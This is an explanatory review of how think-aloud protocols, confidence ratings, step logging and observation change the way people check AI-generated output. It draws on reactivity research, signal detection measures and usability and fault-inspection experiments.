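# How think-aloud, step logging and observation affect the way people check AI output

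## What does it mean for a study to change the checking it measures?

People who use AI systems to draft reports, answer questions or write code have to decide how thoroughly to check the output. Researchers who study that checking usually ask participants to think aloud, rate their confidence, work on a recorded screen or sit beside an observer. Measuring people's behavior can change it, an effect psychologists call reactivity. Some of the careful or careless checking reported in published studies of AI use may therefore result from how it was measured.

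An imaginary analyst asks an AI system for a short report on a company, and two of the report's ten claims are false. Working alone, the analyst opens three of the cited sources, spends six minutes checking, rejects one false claim and accepts the other. A week later, the same analyst reviews a similar report for a research project, with a microphone and screen recorder running and a researcher sitting nearby. This time the analyst opens seven sources, takes fourteen minutes and rejects both false claims, along with one true one. The researcher now has a detailed record of careful checking, but it may not show how the analyst normally checks.

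### What researchers count, and what they count it with

Checking, or verification, is what a person does to find out whether an AI output is correct. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), which develops a questionnaire on the subject, gives the examples of comparing the output with outside sources, consulting an expert and looking up the cited references. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) uses separate codes for students' reports of solving the problem again independently, reading through the AI's steps without redoing them, comparing answers with classmates, asking the AI to check itself, and not checking at all. Some kinds of checking are much easier to record than others. A screen recording shows a student opening a source, but it shows almost nothing of a student rereading a derivation and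 thinking hard about it.

Researchers usually measure effort by the number of sources opened and the time spent. They measure results by the catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that a person identifies as wrong, and the false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that the person rejects. The analyst's catch rate rose from one in two to two in two, and the false alarm rate from none in eight to one in eight. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) calls the corresponding mistakes undercorrection (overlooking an error) and overcorrection (changing something that was right).

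Many studies also measure reliance, which means adopting an AI's recommendation; overreliance means adopting a wrong one. Measuring reliance alone gives little information about checking. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Neither measure shows whether people were right to do so.

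In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 online participants a task close to the analyst's. Participants saw fifteen AI answers about three science articles, with about 30% of the answers wrong. The researchers recorded time, accuracy, acceptance, confidence and whether participants opened the supporting evidence. They also dropped a participant's answers on an article if the participant had opened too little of that evidence. This makes sense when comparing evidence tools, but it means the results could hardly show people accepting or rejecting answers without looking at the evidence, which may be the most common way of handling AI answers.

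Such numbers come from process tracing, which means recording the steps towards a decision through speech, clicks, screen video or eye movements. In a think-aloud study, participants say their thoughts while they work. In other studies, they rate their confidence after each item, log each step on a form, or work with an observer in the room. Even the standard experimental procedure adds a step that few people take at work. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants had to commit to their own answer before they saw the AI's. Some studies also combine instruments. Under the protocol for *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, participants talk through their decisions to a researcher who may ask them to explain a little more.

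### Reactivity and truthful reports

Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, define reactivity as a change in behaviour or performance in response to being measured or observed. Positive reactivity improves performance and negative reactivity worsens it. When people check AI output, whether reactivity counts as positive or negative depends on which measure a researcher picks. The observed analyst caught one more false claim and wrongly rejected one more true one, so the same session shows positive reactivity on the catch rate and negative reactivity on the false alarm rate.

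Whether a verbal report is true and complete is a separate question. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) call a report reactive if speaking changes the thinking, and nonveridical if it omits thoughts or includes ones that never occurred. Either problem can occur without the other. The analyst might truthfully say "I'm looking up the revenue figure" but be looking it up only because they are thinking aloud. Or they might check exactly as usual and mention only half of what they do.

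Reactivity and omissions also require different tests. A researcher can detect reactivity by adding a silent condition, in which a comparison group does the same task without the instrument, but needs a second record of the same session to detect omissions. *Methodological issues in judgment and decision‐making research* reports both kinds of test, using a computer log of the information participants looked up. Speaking changed how long participants took, but not how much they looked up, the pattern of their searches, or the accuracy of their judgments. The tests did not involve AI, but looking things up before judging is a large part of checking.

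Russo and colleagues regard slowing alone as a minor form of reactivity, since few theories predict response times for tasks longer than a few seconds. Slowing matters more in research on checking, because time spent is one of the measures and some of the extra minutes in a think-aloud session may go into talking.

### Four routes from an instrument to behaviour

Speaking, rating and logging take up attention or time that participants could have spent checking the report. Russo and colleagues describe a competition for processing resources, which should be worst when a person has to hold partial results in mind. Their participants added three-digit numbers less accurately while thinking aloud. This competition should make checking worse. An analyst who has to compare a figure across two documents while talking may forget the figure and miss the discrepancy, and one with a deadline will open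 fewer sources. Without a deadline, the session may just run longer. The size of the burden depends partly on whether participants only voice thoughts already in words, translate other thoughts into words, or explain their thinking.

An instrument can also direct attention to something new. In Double and Birney's account, a rating makes certain cues stand out, and performance tends to improve if those cues are relevant to the task. They hypothesise that irrelevant cues harm performance, especially when they crowd out useful ones. Asking the analyst after each of ten claims whether it is correct is a repeated reminder that claims can be incorrect, so one would expect more checking. Asking how confident the analyst feels as a reviewer draws attention to self-image instead, and the effect of that is much harder to predict.

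A study can also change checking by adding work to one of its steps. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 participants review AI readings of greenhouse gas figures in company reports. When participants had to supply the correct value to reject a reading, they made fewer corrections and let more errors stand. That extra work was part of the job rather than a research instrument, but a study that asks for a written reason for every rejection also makes rejecting more work. The prediction is that people do less of whichever step requires the extra work. If rejecting claims takes more work, the catch rate and the false alarm rate should both fall. If participants must log each source they open, they should open fewer.

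The last way a study can change checking is by giving people an audience. People who know that somebody is watching or will see the record may do more of what they think that person approves of. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired freelance workers to categorise images with AI recommendations. Workers switched to the AI's answer less often if an evaluator would see how often they switched. They were no more selective about when to switch, and their accuracy fell. The analyst will probably open more sources and reject more claims when sitting beside a researcher who studies AI errors. In a firm that is proud of its AI tools, the analyst could feel pressure to do less of both. Almog's evaluator helped decide who got further paid work, so a researcher without that power may have less effect.

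Most study methods affect checking through several of these routes at once. Thinking aloud to a researcher takes attention and gives the participant an audience, and the researcher's follow-up questions may draw attention to things the participant had ignored. These effects can partly cancel, so experiments are needed to find the net direction.

### Why a higher catch rate need not mean better checking

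Anyone can catch every false claim by rejecting all ten. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, who are developing a commercial test of AI skills, make the point about test design: a test that scores only the errors caught rewards suspicion. They turn to signal detection theory, which separates how well a person tells false claims from true ones from how ready the person is to reject a claim at all. With H for the catch rate and F for the false alarm rate, the two quantities are:

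d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is zero and lower rates give negative numbers. A larger d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means the person checking is more ready to reject.

Suppose the analyst reviews fifty reports alone and fifty under observation, each with two false claims and eight true ones. Alone, the analyst flags half of the false claims (H = 0.50) and a tenth of the true ones (F = 0.10). Since z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.10) is −1.28, d′ is 1.28 and c is 0.64. Under observation, H rises to 0.70 and F to 0.22, with z values of 0.524 and −0.772. d′ is almost unchanged at 1.30, but c has dropped to 0.12, which means the analyst is now readier to flag claims but hardly better at telling false ones from true ones.

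When observed, the analyst catches 70 of the 100 false claims instead of 50, but wrongly rejects 88 of the 400 true ones instead of 40. Correct judgments fall from 410 to 382 out of 500. The 20 extra catches still outweigh the 48 extra false alarms if missing a false claim does more than 2.4 times the harm of rejecting a true one, as it might in a drug-safety report. But a study that reported only the rise from 50% to 70% would seem to show that observation had made the analyst better at spotting errors.

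Real data on checking show shifts of this kind. Irons and colleagues gave one group of participants the full source article, another a few retrieved passages, and a third an explanation written by a language model. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but acceptance of the AI's answers did. Together, accuracy and acceptance imply the catch and false alarm rates below. The last four columns are approximate because they are calculated from group averages and assume that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

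| Evidence shown (Irons and colleagues) | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 71.5% | 0.74 | 0.09 | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| Retrieved passages | 83.1% | 64.7% | 0.81 | 0.16 | 1.9 | 0.07 |
| Model's explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | 0.40 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 1.15 |

The catch rate doubles between the bottom row and the middle one, but d′ hardly changes. The table shows that people's readiness to reject AI answers can change a lot while their ability to tell good answers from bad stays about the same. It does not measure reactivity, because the rows differ in the evidence on the screen and not in the way the researchers watched.

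The same problem arises in research on misinformation. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a reanalysis of studies of an online game that teaches players to recognise fake news. In all but two cases, players became more inclined to distrust headlines in general but no better at telling true from false. The paper's own experiment, with 150 Indian participants, found no significant change in either. Training can improve discrimination, however. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), it raised analysts' d′ for telling AI-generated images from real ones by 0.36, with only a small and non-significant shift in c. An instrument that made people look harder at the evidence could in principle also improve discrimination, but detecting this would require a study that records false alarms.

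It would also need many claims. A report with two false claims allows only catch rates of 0, 0.5 and 1, and z is infinite at 0 and 1. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of false claims, and does the same for false alarms and true claims. On the two original reports, the corrected d′ rises from about 1.6 for the analyst alone to 1.9 under observation, but one more false alarm under observation would have brought it back down to 1.6. Where natural errors are too rare, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes planting known errors in otherwise verified material and scoring reviewers for false alarms as well as misses.

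### When the change distorts a comparison

Most studies of checking compare groups, and the comparison can be accurate even with a good deal of reactivity. Say a researcher wants to know whether people check more when each claim in a report links to its source. One group gets links, the other doesn't, and an observer sits with everyone. If the observer's presence leads both groups to open the same number of extra sources, the study overstates how much people check but still measures the difference between the groups correctly.

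However, the observer may not affect both groups equally. When every claim has a link beside it, opening a source is an easy way to look diligent, whereas participants without links have to search for one. The observer might then increase checking a lot in the group with links and very little in the other, and the researcher would credit the links with an effect that occurs only when someone is watching. This is condition-dependent reactivity, which means reactivity that differs between the groups a study compares and so distorts the difference between them. It can also hide a real effect, for example if the observer makes everyone open every source.

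Double and Birney give examples from memory research, where participants often rate how well they have learned each item. In one experiment, words in a very small font were easier to recall, but only when participants did not make these ratings. A researcher who always collected ratings would have concluded that font size made no difference. In other experiments, the ratings widened the gap in recall between related and unrelated word pairs. These studies did not involve checking AI output, but the design problem applies directly to experiments on AI interfaces, which often collect a confidence rating on every item in every group.

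A study can change how people perform even when the average stays the same. Double and Birney describe one of their experiments in which giving confidence ratings did not change mean performance on a reasoning test, because people with high self-confidence did better and people with low self-confidence did worse. Random assignment would spread both kinds of people evenly across two versions of an interface, but it can't do this when the study compares experts with novices, who may well differ in self-confidence before the study begins.

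## Does thinking aloud change how well people perform a task?

On average, people who only say their thoughts aloud while they work get about as many answers right as people who work in silence, but they take longer. People who have to describe or explain what they are doing tend to do better than those who work in silence. Results vary a good deal around these averages. In one experiment, thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on one task and lowered it by 14 on another.

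### What people can say without thinking differently

The standard account of think-aloud comes from Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They treat thinking as a sequence of states, each depending on what the person was attending to just before. People hold what they are attending to in short-term memory, which has room for perhaps four familiar items. New items push out old ones, and knowledge in long-term memory has to come back into short-term memory before the person can report it.

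Their example is multiplying 17 by 45 in one's head. The person attends in turn to the 45, the 7, the carried 3, the intermediate product 315 and finally 765, and can report each one while attending to it. But nobody can report how they know that 7 times 5 is 35, because they retrieve the answer from long-term memory in a single step. With practice, longer procedures also become a single step, so an experienced accountant may see at a glance that a figure is wrong without being able to say how they know.

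Speaking adds a step to this process. If a thought is already in words, the person only has to voice it, which on this account doesn't interfere with the task. If the thought is an image or an impression, they first have to find words for it, which takes time and a little mental capacity. The words still describe something the person was already attending to, so the same thought should come next. People may work more slowly and leave some thoughts unspoken when the task is demanding, but they should reach the same answer through the same sequence of thoughts.

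Asking people for reasons is different because they often have none in short-term memory to report and have to work them out. These reasons then occupy their attention, and later thoughts follow from them. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, add that a person explaining something to a listener has to unpack compressed thoughts, make clear what those thoughts refer to and correct badly worded sentences. They argue that this pushes people towards more orderly and rigorous strategies, which are easier to communicate.

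### Three levels of verbalization in checking an AI answer

Ericsson and Simon sort speech into three levels by how much a person has to do before speaking. Suppose the analyst is checking an AI system's claim that a company's revenue rose by 12%, from €40 million to €46 million.

| Level | What happens before speaking | What the analyst might say | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, as the thought is already in words | "Forty to forty-six, that's fifteen percent" | None |
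| 2 | The analyst puts an image or impression into words | "This bar is shorter than last year's" | Slower work, same sequence of thoughts |
| 3 | The analyst selects, infers or explains | "I trust this source because… no, it's the company's own press release" | Different thoughts, and perhaps a different verdict |

In the Level 3 case, a researcher asks why the analyst trusts the source. The analyst had not considered this, so they look up who published it and then open the audited accounts. The screen recording shows that the analyst opened one more source, but a reader can't tell from the source count that the question prompted it.

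Besides "why" questions, Ericsson and Simon include in Level 3 any instruction to report only one kind of thought, such as asking drivers to call out every traffic hazard they notice, because people then have to keep checking whether each thought qualifies. A researcher who asks participants to speak up whenever they spot a possible error in an AI answer is making the same sort of request, and is also telling them to expect errors.

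To keep participants at the first two levels, a researcher has to say very little. In a web-search study by Choi and Arguello (2026), the moderator only asked participants who had gone quiet to keep talking. Participants may still explain themselves, because many people, especially students, do so out of habit. Ericsson and Simon therefore recommend warm-up exercises such as multiplying 24 by 36 aloud. Thinking aloud normally produces fragments like "carry the 2" and "one forty four". Full sentences addressed to the researcher suggest that a participant has started explaining.

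### Early experiments on speaking and explaining

The 1980 paper reviews several studies that compared thinking aloud with working silently. In a 1973 experiment by Karpf, participants had to work out which feature of a pair of letters, such as size or colour, marked the correct one. The 40 people who thought aloud solved about as many problems as the 20 who worked silently, but took about 50% longer. That fits the prediction for Level 2, since the letters were visual but easy to put into words. Newell and Simon compared seven people who thought aloud while searching for logic proofs with 64 people at another university who had worked silently. Both groups tried much the same steps, including the same dead ends.

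One early result fits less well. In experiments with a sliding-tile puzzle, people who thought aloud made more moves on the first few problems than people who worked silently, as if they were planning less. But they also told an experimenter which tiles to move, while the silent participants sat alone and typed their moves into a computer. Either of these differences could have produced the result.

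The clearest evidence on explaining came from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In 1962, Gagné and Smith asked some participants to give a reason for every move while they practised on two to five disks. These participants found shorter solutions during practice, and later solved a six-disk version in fewer moves and less time than people who had not given reasons. Wilder and Harvey then had one group state their reasons aloud and another state them only to themselves. Both groups needed fewer moves than a control group, and neither took longer. The benefit apparently came from having to think of a reason, and saying it aloud added nothing.

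In a third experiment, Davis and colleagues told participants only once, at the start, to give reasons. The instruction made no difference to performance on the practice problem, and Ericsson and Simon suspect that people busy with a hard puzzle stopped following it. However, the same participants needed fewer moves on the later six-disk problem. Having an experimenter in the room improved performance on the practice problem, whether or not people had to give reasons.

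Explaining can also help people learn from material someone else has written, which is closer to reading an AI answer. The 1998 paper describes an experiment by Chi and colleagues in which students prompted to explain a text to themselves remembered and understood more of it than a control group. Later meta-analyses in mathematics also found small to moderate gains from such prompts, although in some studies the prompts made no difference or did harm. Understanding a text better should make its contradictions easier to notice. It doesn't help much with a fluent, consistent claim that is false, which a reader can only catch by looking elsewhere or already knowing the answer.

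### The meta-analysis of 94 studies

Fox, Ericsson and Best tested the theory in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (2011), a meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who spoke during a task with people who did the same task without speaking.

For think-aloud, the average effect on performance was r = −.03, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Here r is the correlation between speaking and performance, and a negative value means that the speaking group did worse. With groups of equal size, it converts to a difference in standard deviations:

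d = 2r / √(1 − r²) ≈ −0.06

That is a very small difference. On a test that half of all participants pass, 48.5% of those thinking aloud would pass, compared with 51.5% of those working silently. The result held after Fox and colleagues controlled for other factors, including whether a task was mainly visual. People asked to describe or explain their thoughts and actions performed significantly better than those who worked silently. Every kind of verbal report tended to slow people down.

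These averages depend on how the researchers sorted the studies. According to Altuntaç's student thesis on usability testing, *The Comparison of Concurrent and Retrospective Think Aloud Methods*, they divided the instructions into think-aloud, explanatory, directed and unspecified, and these categories can overlap. Participants given an ordinary think-aloud instruction may still explain themselves. Moving a few such studies to another category could change both averages. Ericsson co-wrote both the theory and the meta-analysis, so it would be useful for someone with no stake in the theory to repeat the sorting.

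Publication bias is another concern. Reviewing the evidence available in 1989, Russo and colleagues worried that researchers who find think-aloud to be reactive may not pursue or publish the result. They counted fourteen studies with suitable tasks and instructions. Testing for reactivity was a main goal in seven of them, and four of those seven found that people thinking aloud were slower or solved fewer problems in a fixed time. The seven studies without that goal typically had fewer participants and trials, and found no reactivity.

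How much the slowdown matters depends on the deadline. Ericsson and Simon note that most experiments tell participants to take their time. Someone who works 50% more slowly, as Karpf's participants did, can still get every problem right if there is no deadline. But with the same slowdown, an analyst who normally checks ten claims in 15 minutes would check only six or seven in that time.

### Tasks on which accuracy changed

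Russo and colleagues tested the theory on four tasks. Two of them, anagrams and gambles, met its conditions for thinking aloud to leave accuracy unchanged. Thinking aloud seemed more likely to affect accuracy on the other two. Adding three-digit numbers puts a heavy load on short-term memory, and Raven's matrices, a reasoning test in which people find the missing piece of a visual pattern, require them to turn pictures into words.

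| Task | Change in accuracy | Time in silence | Time thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better gamble | +20 points | 33.8 s | 41.2 s |
| Anagrams | No reliable change | 14.2 s | 20.4 s |
| Adding three numbers | −14 points | 14.8 s | 15.9 s |
| Raven's matrices | No reliable change | 35.8 s | 38.4 s |

The result for the gambles fits the theory poorly. A typical problem offered a 32% chance of $6.90 or a 54% chance of $4.30, and participants had to pick the one worth more on average. That takes tedious mental multiplication, so people may be tempted to estimate. Russo and colleagues suggest that participants put in the extra work because they expected others to hear their mistakes, though they call this speculation. People checking a percentage in an AI report can also estimate instead of calculating, so thinking aloud might improve their checking for the same reason.

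The experiment had only 24 students, who did each task under different conditions, so every change in accuracy is a difference between six people thinking aloud and six others working silently. Each group did 270 problems, but that doesn't fully make up for having so few people.

A larger exception involves age. In *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes*, Fox and Charness (2010) first tested 30 younger and 31 older adults. Older adults who thought aloud gained the equivalent of 11 IQ points on Raven's matrices, as Double and Birney report, while younger adults did not benefit. On the usual IQ scale, that gain would move an average person above roughly three quarters of the population. The researchers had not asked participants for explanations. Thinking aloud made no difference on three other tasks, including mental multiplication, and a test found no support for the idea that it helped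 older people ignore irrelevant information. The cause is still unclear, but a study of AI users that recruits only students could miss such an effect.

### When describing something makes performance worse

Describing something can also worsen performance. In a 1990 experiment by Schooler and Engstler-Schooler, people who described a face they had seen were later worse at recognising it than people who had not described it. The researchers called this verbal overshadowing, and proposed that describing a face draws attention to features that are easy to put into words and away from those that are not.

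Ericsson replies that the procedure prescribes what people say. Participants had to describe each facial feature in as much detail as possible and keep going for five minutes, rather than voice whatever came to mind. That is a fair defence of think-aloud, but describing can still do harm. It doesn't always, since Ericsson and Simon's 1980 review includes an experiment in which describing visual scenes made people much better at recognising them. Someone who judges by overall impression whether an AI-generated portrait resembles a real person might do worse after listing its features. Checking a written claim depends much less on such impressions.

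Studies conflict on whether thinking aloud helps people solve problems that seem to need a sudden insight. *Opening the black box* (Garg, Shelat and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1993 study in which it made people worse at solving them. But *Tell Us What You Really Think* (Byrd, Joseph and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which it helped people find a word that goes with three others, such as "tree" for "apple", "family" and "house".

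### Tests since 2011

The strongest challenge since the meta-analysis comes from a study of graph reading. In *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, Ali and Peebles (2013) gave 60 students six line graphs, each relating three variables. Students who thought aloud interpreted fewer graphs correctly than those who studied them silently and then reported what they had understood. The theory gave little reason to expect this, because the information stayed in view throughout and was easy to put into words.

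Ali and Peebles also tested two other explanations. One group thought aloud alone in the room, and another thought aloud and then summarised the graph for the experimenter. Both scored much closer to the ordinary think-aloud group than to the silent one, so neither the experimenter's presence nor the final summary seems to explain the difference. Each group had only 15 people, so the result needs repeating. It still deserves attention, because people must read a chart correctly before they can check an AI's claim against it.

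Byrd and colleagues found no such harm on the verbal Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of ten questions with tempting wrong answers. One question is what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place. The answer is second, but many people think "first". Checking AI output also involves resisting tempting wrong answers, although the checker is shown an answer instead of having to come up with one.

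The two studies had 201 participants in total, but only the first compared people thinking aloud (47) with people working silently (52). It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations and could easily have missed a smaller one. After each answer, participants in both groups also had to say whether the tempting wrong answer had crossed their mind. That question may have made everyone warier on the next item, which would make any effect of thinking aloud harder to detect.

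Other recent comparisons also found little effect, but they have limits too. Garg and colleagues had people think aloud or silently without giving them a task. Only three of 21 qualities of thought differed between the two conditions, including how often people had private thoughts. The study did not measure performance, but the difference in private thoughts is a reason to wonder whether people checking AI output would voice a thought like "I can't be bothered to check this one".

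*Discrepancy between performance and feedback affects mathematics student teachers' self-efficacy* compares scores across two studies to see whether thinking aloud had affected them. The scores initially differed by ten percentage points. When the researchers counted only the questions used in both studies, the difference fell to four points and was not statistically significant. Comparing separate studies gives weaker evidence than including a randomised silent group would.

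Participants' own impressions are not a good substitute for such a group. In *Are L2 listener verbal reports reactive?*, Yeldham and Chen (2025) interviewed 14 language learners who had given verbal reports during a listening test. The learners believed that reporting had affected them, but the experiment they took part in found no evidence of this.

### Why an average near zero can hide large effects

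A meta-analytic average describes a collection of tasks, and the true effect may differ from one task to the next. Suppose these true effects have a mean of −.03 and a standard deviation of 0.15, a figure chosen only for illustration. About 95% of tasks would then have effects between

−.03 − 1.96 × 0.15 = −.32 and −.03 + 1.96 × 0.15 = +.26

In standard deviations of performance, that range runs from a loss of about 0.7 to a gain of about 0.5. It would be hard to see in individual studies. The 94 studies averaged about 37 participants each, and in a simple two-group study of that size, chance alone moves r by about 0.17 in either direction.

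In the experiment by Russo and colleagues, thinking aloud had no significant effect on accuracy when averaged over all four tasks, because accuracy rose on gambles and fell on addition, and the two changes largely cancelled out.

Individuals can differ in the same way. Yeldham and Chen list each learner's listening scores with and without questions from the researcher during the verbal report. The averages are close, at about 53% with questions and 51% without, but they don't show how much individual learners differed. One learner scored 52% with questions and 27% without, while another scored 39% with questions and 64% without. Some of this difference is surely noise, since each score comes from a short test.

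Applying the average to checking AI output is an extrapolation, because Karpf's letter pairs, the gambles, Raven's matrices and the reflection test all require people to produce their own answers. People checking AI output judge an answer they didn't produce, and they could accept it without doing any work. Having to speak continuously may make it harder to accept an answer this way.

Thinking aloud can also change how people check without changing their accuracy. If it leads someone to catch one more false claim but also to wrongly reject one more true one, the number of correct judgments stays the same, and an experiment that scored only accuracy would show no reactivity.

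## Does thinking aloud change how people search, inspect and look for errors?

Thinking aloud usually slows people down when they search websites or inspect images, but has little consistent effect on how well they do. When researchers also ask for explanations, people move around websites more and report fewer suspected faults.

The closest evidence comes from studies of people searching for information, using unfamiliar websites or looking for faults, not checking AI output. A brief search of preprints found no experiment that randomly assigned people to check AI answers either aloud or in silence, although one may exist elsewhere. In *Show me the evidence*, five people aged 24 to 66 thought aloud while judging AI fact-checks, but their comments can't show whether they would have reached different verdicts in silence.

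### What searchers noticed about thinking aloud

Choi and Arguello (2026), in *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking*, asked 44 university employees to spend 30 minutes searching the web and taking notes on how gut bacteria affect physical and mental health. All participants thought aloud, with a moderator in the room. Afterwards, they rated how much thinking aloud had affected their approach and explained the rating in a few sentences. The researchers sorted these comments into 21 effects, seven negative and fourteen positive.

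The comments most relevant to checking were mixed. Eight people said that talking divided their attention, seven said it took extra time, and three felt self-conscious. But five said it prompted them to check whether they had understood what they were reading. Another five said it made them more intentional, including one who wrote that describing the search "made me second guess why I was doing it that way".

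One participant reported several of these effects. Wondering when to speak again sometimes distracted them from the reading. They also took the research more seriously "so I didn't sound stupid", and they stuck to a path once they had chosen it aloud. Someone affected in the same ways while checking an AI report might open more sources but read them less attentively, and might be slow to abandon an unproductive search.

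The counts don't show how common each effect was, because people answered an open question. The 39 who didn't mention checking their comprehension may still have done more of it. Participants also didn't do the same search in silence, so they were comparing the session with a guess about how they would otherwise have worked. The fixed 30 minutes makes that guess harder. If talking makes each step take 20% longer, people fit only 25 minutes' worth of searching into the session and can't know what they would have found in another five minutes.

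People can also be wrong about whether thinking aloud helps them. Three of the searchers said that it helped them understand better or faster. In a thesis experiment by Wang, 30 native Chinese speakers read an English passage, half of them while thinking aloud. The silent half understood the passage better and were better at recognising its phrasal verbs. The experiment was small, and the readers were working in a second language, but many people who check AI output in English are also working in a second language.

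Choi and Arguello tested whether thinking aloud does most harm to people with little working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate information over short periods. They divided participants into two groups of 22 by their scores on a memory test and found no significant differences between the groups. The high-memory group mentioned twice as many drawbacks of thinking aloud, 22 against 11, which may mean that talking interferes with monitoring they already do silently.

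### Experiments with websites and software

Reactivity matters to researchers who test websites because they often ask users to think aloud and then redesign the site around the difficulties they see. Hertzum (2024), in *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests*, combined the results of 29 studies, each comparing people who thought aloud while using a product with people who used it in silence and talked about it afterwards.

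Across 16 comparisons with 520 users, success rates were about 4% higher in relative terms in the silent groups, but this difference could easily be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% lower to 15% higher). People thinking aloud took longer in all nine comparisons that reported task times, by 4% to 22%, with a simple average of about 13%. The user-research firm MeasuringU puts the increase at about 20%, based on studies without a moderator.

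The silent groups may not have worked as people normally do, because they may have known they would have to discuss their work later. Talking between tasks may also affect how people work. Hertzum describes an experiment by Willis and McDonald in which people who talked after every task worked more slowly and made more errors than people who talked only at the end of the session.

MeasuringU also found that thinking aloud tends to double the dropout rate, which can make people seem to check better when only the mix of participants has changed. Suppose 40 of every 100 recruits are hasty and catch 30% of false claims, while the other 60 catch 70%. If ten hasty people leave the silent group and twenty leave the think-aloud group, the average catch rate among those who remain is 57% in the silent group and 60% in the think-aloud group.

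The effects on behaviour depend heavily on what researchers ask people to say. Hertzum, Hansen and Andersen (2009), in *Scrutinising usability evaluation*, compared silent website users with two groups who thought aloud. One group followed the classic procedure and only voiced their thoughts, which made tasks longer but otherwise had little or no effect. The other group followed the relaxed procedure common in usability testing, where evaluators also invite reasons, opinions and feelings. These users took longer too, but they also moved around more within and between pages, spent a larger part of the task looking around in general, and had a higher mental workload.

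A study that used relaxed think-aloud could therefore record more navigation and report it as more thorough checking. Some of the extra navigation might be checking, but a person can also open another page to have something to comment on, and looking around a page is different from comparing one figure with another.

### Deadlines and interruptions

People at work often face deadlines and incoming messages while they check AI output. Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013), in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*, studied interruptions and time constraints using a code-breaking game similar to Mastermind. Players had eight guesses to find a four-digit code. After each guess, the screen showed how many digits were correct, but not which ones. Sixteen people thought aloud in the classic way and sixteen received no instruction about speaking. Each person attempted 24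 codes. As in checking, players have to keep testing an idea against several pieces of evidence, though they produce the answers themselves.

For half the codes, players had only 25 seconds per guess. This made the game much harder, but it didn't make thinking aloud more harmful. People thinking aloud solved 44% of codes with the limit and 72% without it, compared with 38% and 62% for the control group. Neither the overall difference between the groups nor the limit's effect on that difference was statistically significant. However, a limit on each guess is less demanding than a deadline for a whole report, which people can miss just by working through the claims more slowly.

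Interruptions had a stranger effect. On some codes, a sound, a white square or both interrupted players every 15 to 25 seconds, and they had to click on a bar and match some coloured shapes. Players worked on the other codes without interruptions. The table gives average times for solved codes only.

| Signal (Hertzum and Holmegaard) | Solved, control | Solved, aloud | Time, control | Time, aloud |
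|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 50% | 63% | 74 s | 108 s |
| Sound | 55% | 52% | 97 s | 106 s |
| White square | 39% | 63% | 83 s | 106 s |
| Both | 52% | 51% | 91 s | 92 s |

The effect of thinking aloud on both the share of codes solved and the time taken depended on the kind of interruption. The 24-point gain with the white square was the only significant difference in solution rates within a row. Hertzum and Holmegaard consider whether speech and sounds compete for the same channel, but this explains only part of the results. People thinking aloud took longer to deal with each interruption, 3.7 seconds against 3.4. The groups did not differ in rated workload.

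Each group had only sixteen people, so the exact pattern may not replicate. But it suggests that a pilot study in a quiet laboratory could misjudge how much thinking aloud affects checking in a busy office.

Explaining one's actions may be riskier than thinking aloud in time-critical tasks. Hertzum and Holmegaard describe an experiment by Dickson, McLennan and Omodei in which people fought a simulated forest fire. Those who gave reasons for their actions did worse than those who worked silently. Those who only thought aloud came in between and did not differ reliably from either group. Most checking of AI output can pause while a person speaks, so this result probably matters more for someone supervising an AI system that acts in real time.

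### Tasks where people look for faults

People searching a website or playing a code game still don't have to decide whether something is wrong, which is the central part of checking. Proofreading, auditing and code review would be the closest comparisons. Inspecting a website for faults is fairly similar to these, because inspectors also examine finished work and can raise false alarms.

In McDonald, Cockton and Irons (2020), *The impact of thinking-aloud on usability inspection*, twelve student analysts inspected two travel websites and predicted which features would cause problems for users. They worked both in silence and while thinking aloud with explanations. Silent inspection produced more predictions, but a greater proportion of the predictions made while thinking aloud were accurate.

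A higher proportion of accurate predictions can come from reporting only the most obvious faults rather than from better checking. Say an inspector working silently lists 20 suspected faults, of which 10 are real, and another, who has to explain each suspicion, lists 12, of which 8 are real. The accurate share rises from 50% to 67%, but the second inspector misses two more real faults while raising six fewer false alarms. People who have to explain may drop the suspicions they find hardest to justify, and some of those will be right.

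The analysts also inspected the sites differently when explaining aloud. They more often pursued a goal that a user might have and drew on a wider range of knowledge, whereas in silence they favoured searching through the system. For an AI report, the equivalent contrast might be between trying to use it for a decision and reading it claim by claim. Someone trying to use the report could notice a missing assumption that a line-by-line reader would overlook, but could also miss a false figure in an appendix.

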